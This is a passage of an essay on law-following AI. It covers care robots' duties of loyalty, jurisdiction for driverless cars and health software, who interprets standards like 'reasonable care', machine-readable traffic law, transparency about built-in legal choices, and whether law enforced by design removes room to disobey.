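Coaching works less well when it is unclear who the robot is acting for. A care home may own the robot and a daughter may pay the bills, while the resident is the person it bathes. Boeglin says the law has criteria for when one person owes another special duties, and that under these the assistant should put its user before its developer. The criteria might not put the resident first, though, because the care home gives the robot its instructions. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a suggestion that AI systems could owe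 duties of loyalty to a broad set of people and balance them. For a dressing robot, it would be better to have a simpler rule that puts the person it touches first.

Boeglin also argues that law is easy for machines to learn, because it offers many decided cases and lawyers agree more about legality than people do about ethics. As evidence, Boeglin cites the more than 90% of American trial court decisions that are upheld on appeal. This figure overstates the agreement, because appeal courts often defer to the trial judge and can uphold a decision they would not have made themselves. The contrast with ethics still seems right, because ethics has no comparable set of decided cases.

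Boeglin uses Prakken's distinction between rule-guided and rule-governed machines to answer the objection that nobody could obey every law. The AI could focus on laws that carry serious penalties and that officials regularly enforce. That would be a poor guide for a care robot, because hardly anyone enforces the law against ignoring a person's quiet refusal of care in a bedroom.

### Crossing a border

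Deciding which law a driverless car must follow is usually simple, because the traffic law of the place where it is driving applies. The car can use satellite positioning to detect that it has crossed from the Netherlands into Germany, then load the German rules. But loading new rules is not always enough. German law includes a duty to consult a human supervisor, so the operator of a Dutch car who employs no supervisor has to hire one or keep the car out of Germany.

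Health software may have no single location. A patient from Utah might be in a Nevada hotel when she asks for a repeat prescription from a company based in a third state with servers in a fourth. Kolt and colleagues list all these places as possible grounds for deciding which law applies, along with the location of other people the system affects. They recommend testing whether AI systems can work out the right jurisdiction. Until a system can do that reliably, it could refuse to prescribe outside the state that approved it. That rule would be inconvenient for travellers but easy to check.

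Boeglin sees local variation as an advantage because developers could tune AI to each country's laws and culture instead of imposing one country's values everywhere. Boeglin admits that some countries' laws discriminate by race, religion or sex, and that AI would be tuned to those too. The same model of care robot might also keep a woman's secret from her husband in one country and tell him in another.

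### Who decides what "reasonable" means?

Even within one country, somebody has to turn "reasonable care" into a machine's behaviour. The legal scholar Harry Surden uses tax software to show how programmers interpret the law. Suppose a tax code lets people deduct the cost of a room they use "mainly" for work, and a woman works in her spare room three days a week. The software can't calculate her tax without a yes or a no, so a programmer has to settle the question in advance. An accountant could have told her that the point was arguable, but the software just shows her a figure, and a million other customers get the same reading of "mainly" without knowing that anyone chose it.

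A car manufacturer does the same when it chooses between readings of the German rule on following distances, and its choice becomes the law in practice for every car it sells. By contrast, a human driver who follows too closely makes a mistake on one road, and other drivers make different mistakes. Participants in the 2025 workshop pointed out that designers also have to decide how a machine should resolve conflicts of interest, such as those between consumers and companies. The machine then carries out those decisions on a large scale.

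The workshop also discussed how to define reasonable behaviour for an AI. According to the proceedings, jurors who judge whether someone was negligent give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to what it costs, and language models do too. This could be a problem for driverless cars, because if one company's cars make up most of the traffic, jurors would be judging the company against its own practices. But courts do not have to accept common practice as reasonable. Boeglin cites a 1932 American case in which a court found it unreasonable for a tugboat to have no radio, although most tugboats had none.

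Another proposal from the workshop would treat an AI as unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for humans and AI doing the same thing. Suppose human drivers cause four injuries per million miles, driverless cars cause one on average, and a particular model causes two. While driverless cars cover a tenth of all miles, the combined rate is 3.7, so the model passes. Once they cover nine-tenths, the rate is 1.3 and it fails. It makes sense for the standard to rise as the technology improves, but an average rate would not reveal that a car drives badly near school buses if it drives well everywhere else.

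### Taking the decision away from the manufacturer

Governments could publish traffic law in a form that cars can read directly. This would suit speed limits, priority at junctions and the hours of bus lanes, where a public authority has already fixed the content. Every manufacturer would use the same version, and no programmer would have to guess what the law requires. But any mistake in the official version would appear in every make of car at once. The Virginia formula, for example, contained a mistake that let a driver make way for an ambulance "eventually". The legislature should therefore provide that the ordinary text prevails whenever the two differ.

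If officials used language models to write the code, AI would be shaping the law that governs it. Kolt and colleagues warn about this kind of circularity, and Nay insists that only humans should make law. A person with legal authority would at least have to read each rule closely enough to notice the word "eventually" before approving it.

For standards like reasonable care, the people writing an official code would have to invent numbers that the legislature never chose. The joint standards that Prakken favours seem better suited to setting such numbers. Government and industry could set a following distance openly and revise it when brakes improve. But the companies know most about the technology and could shape the standard to fit whatever their cars already do. Cyclists and care home residents would need a say in the standard, and people paid to help them understand the engineering.

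Courts have the clearest authority to say what the law means, but they can rule only on cases that reach them, and a company can settle a claim before a judge decides it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having AI agents act on a prediction of what a court would decide. The prediction would have to leave out anything that changes the outcome without changing the law, such as the chance of bribing a judge or hiding evidence. They also worry that a single trial judge with an eccentric view could change overnight how every law-following agent behaves. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country.

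The quickest remedy is to make companies publish the legal choices they have built in. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to be able to see the instructions that developers give their systems and their decisions about which laws to follow. The recall report on Tesla's rolling stops is a useful example because it lists seven conditions that anyone who has used a junction can evaluate. A trained model has no such list to publish, but its maker could report how it behaves in a set of standard situations, such as how fast it passes a parked van outside a school. Publication would let regulators, rivals or worried parents challenge a bad choice before someone gets hurt, though it would not make that choice lawful.

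### Room to disobey

Several legal scholars worry about building law into technology at all, including Roger Brownsword, Ugo Pagallo, Massimo Durante and Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal philosopher who led the COHUBICOL project. They argue that law enforced by design removes people's room to contest or disobey it. For example, drivers can choose to exceed a speed limit on a sign, and may have to defend that choice in court, but a device that cuts the engine at 50 km/h takes the choice away.

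According to the workshop proceedings, people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators also write some rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally. O'Keefe and colleagues, citing an article by Bart Custers, add that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

Much of this concern disappears when the constraint falls only on the machine. A dressing robot that cannot continue after a refusal takes no choice away from the woman it is dressing. She has more control than she would with an impatient carer, and nobody loses anything of value when the robot cannot commit battery. The case of a driverless car is less clear. Its passengers cannot make it speed. Taxi passengers don't control the accelerator either, but they can ask the driver to speed, and the driver might sometimes agree.

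The concern returns when a machine can keep a person from something they want. Suppose the law bans visitors from care homes during an epidemic, and a woman comes to see her dying mother. A nurse might let her in for ten minutes and accept the consequences. If the authorities prosecuted the nurse, a court would have to consider whether the ban should apply to the dying, and legislators might change it because of the publicity. A robot that always obeys the ban would keep the woman out, and there would be no prosecution and perhaps no publicity.

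The robot could tell the daughter which rule it is applying, keep a record she can use to challenge the ban, and connect her at once to a manager who can open the door. The manager would then have to make the decision the nurse used to make, and answer for it. Letting the robot break the law in sympathetic cases instead would be a bad solution, because nobody could predict when it would do so.
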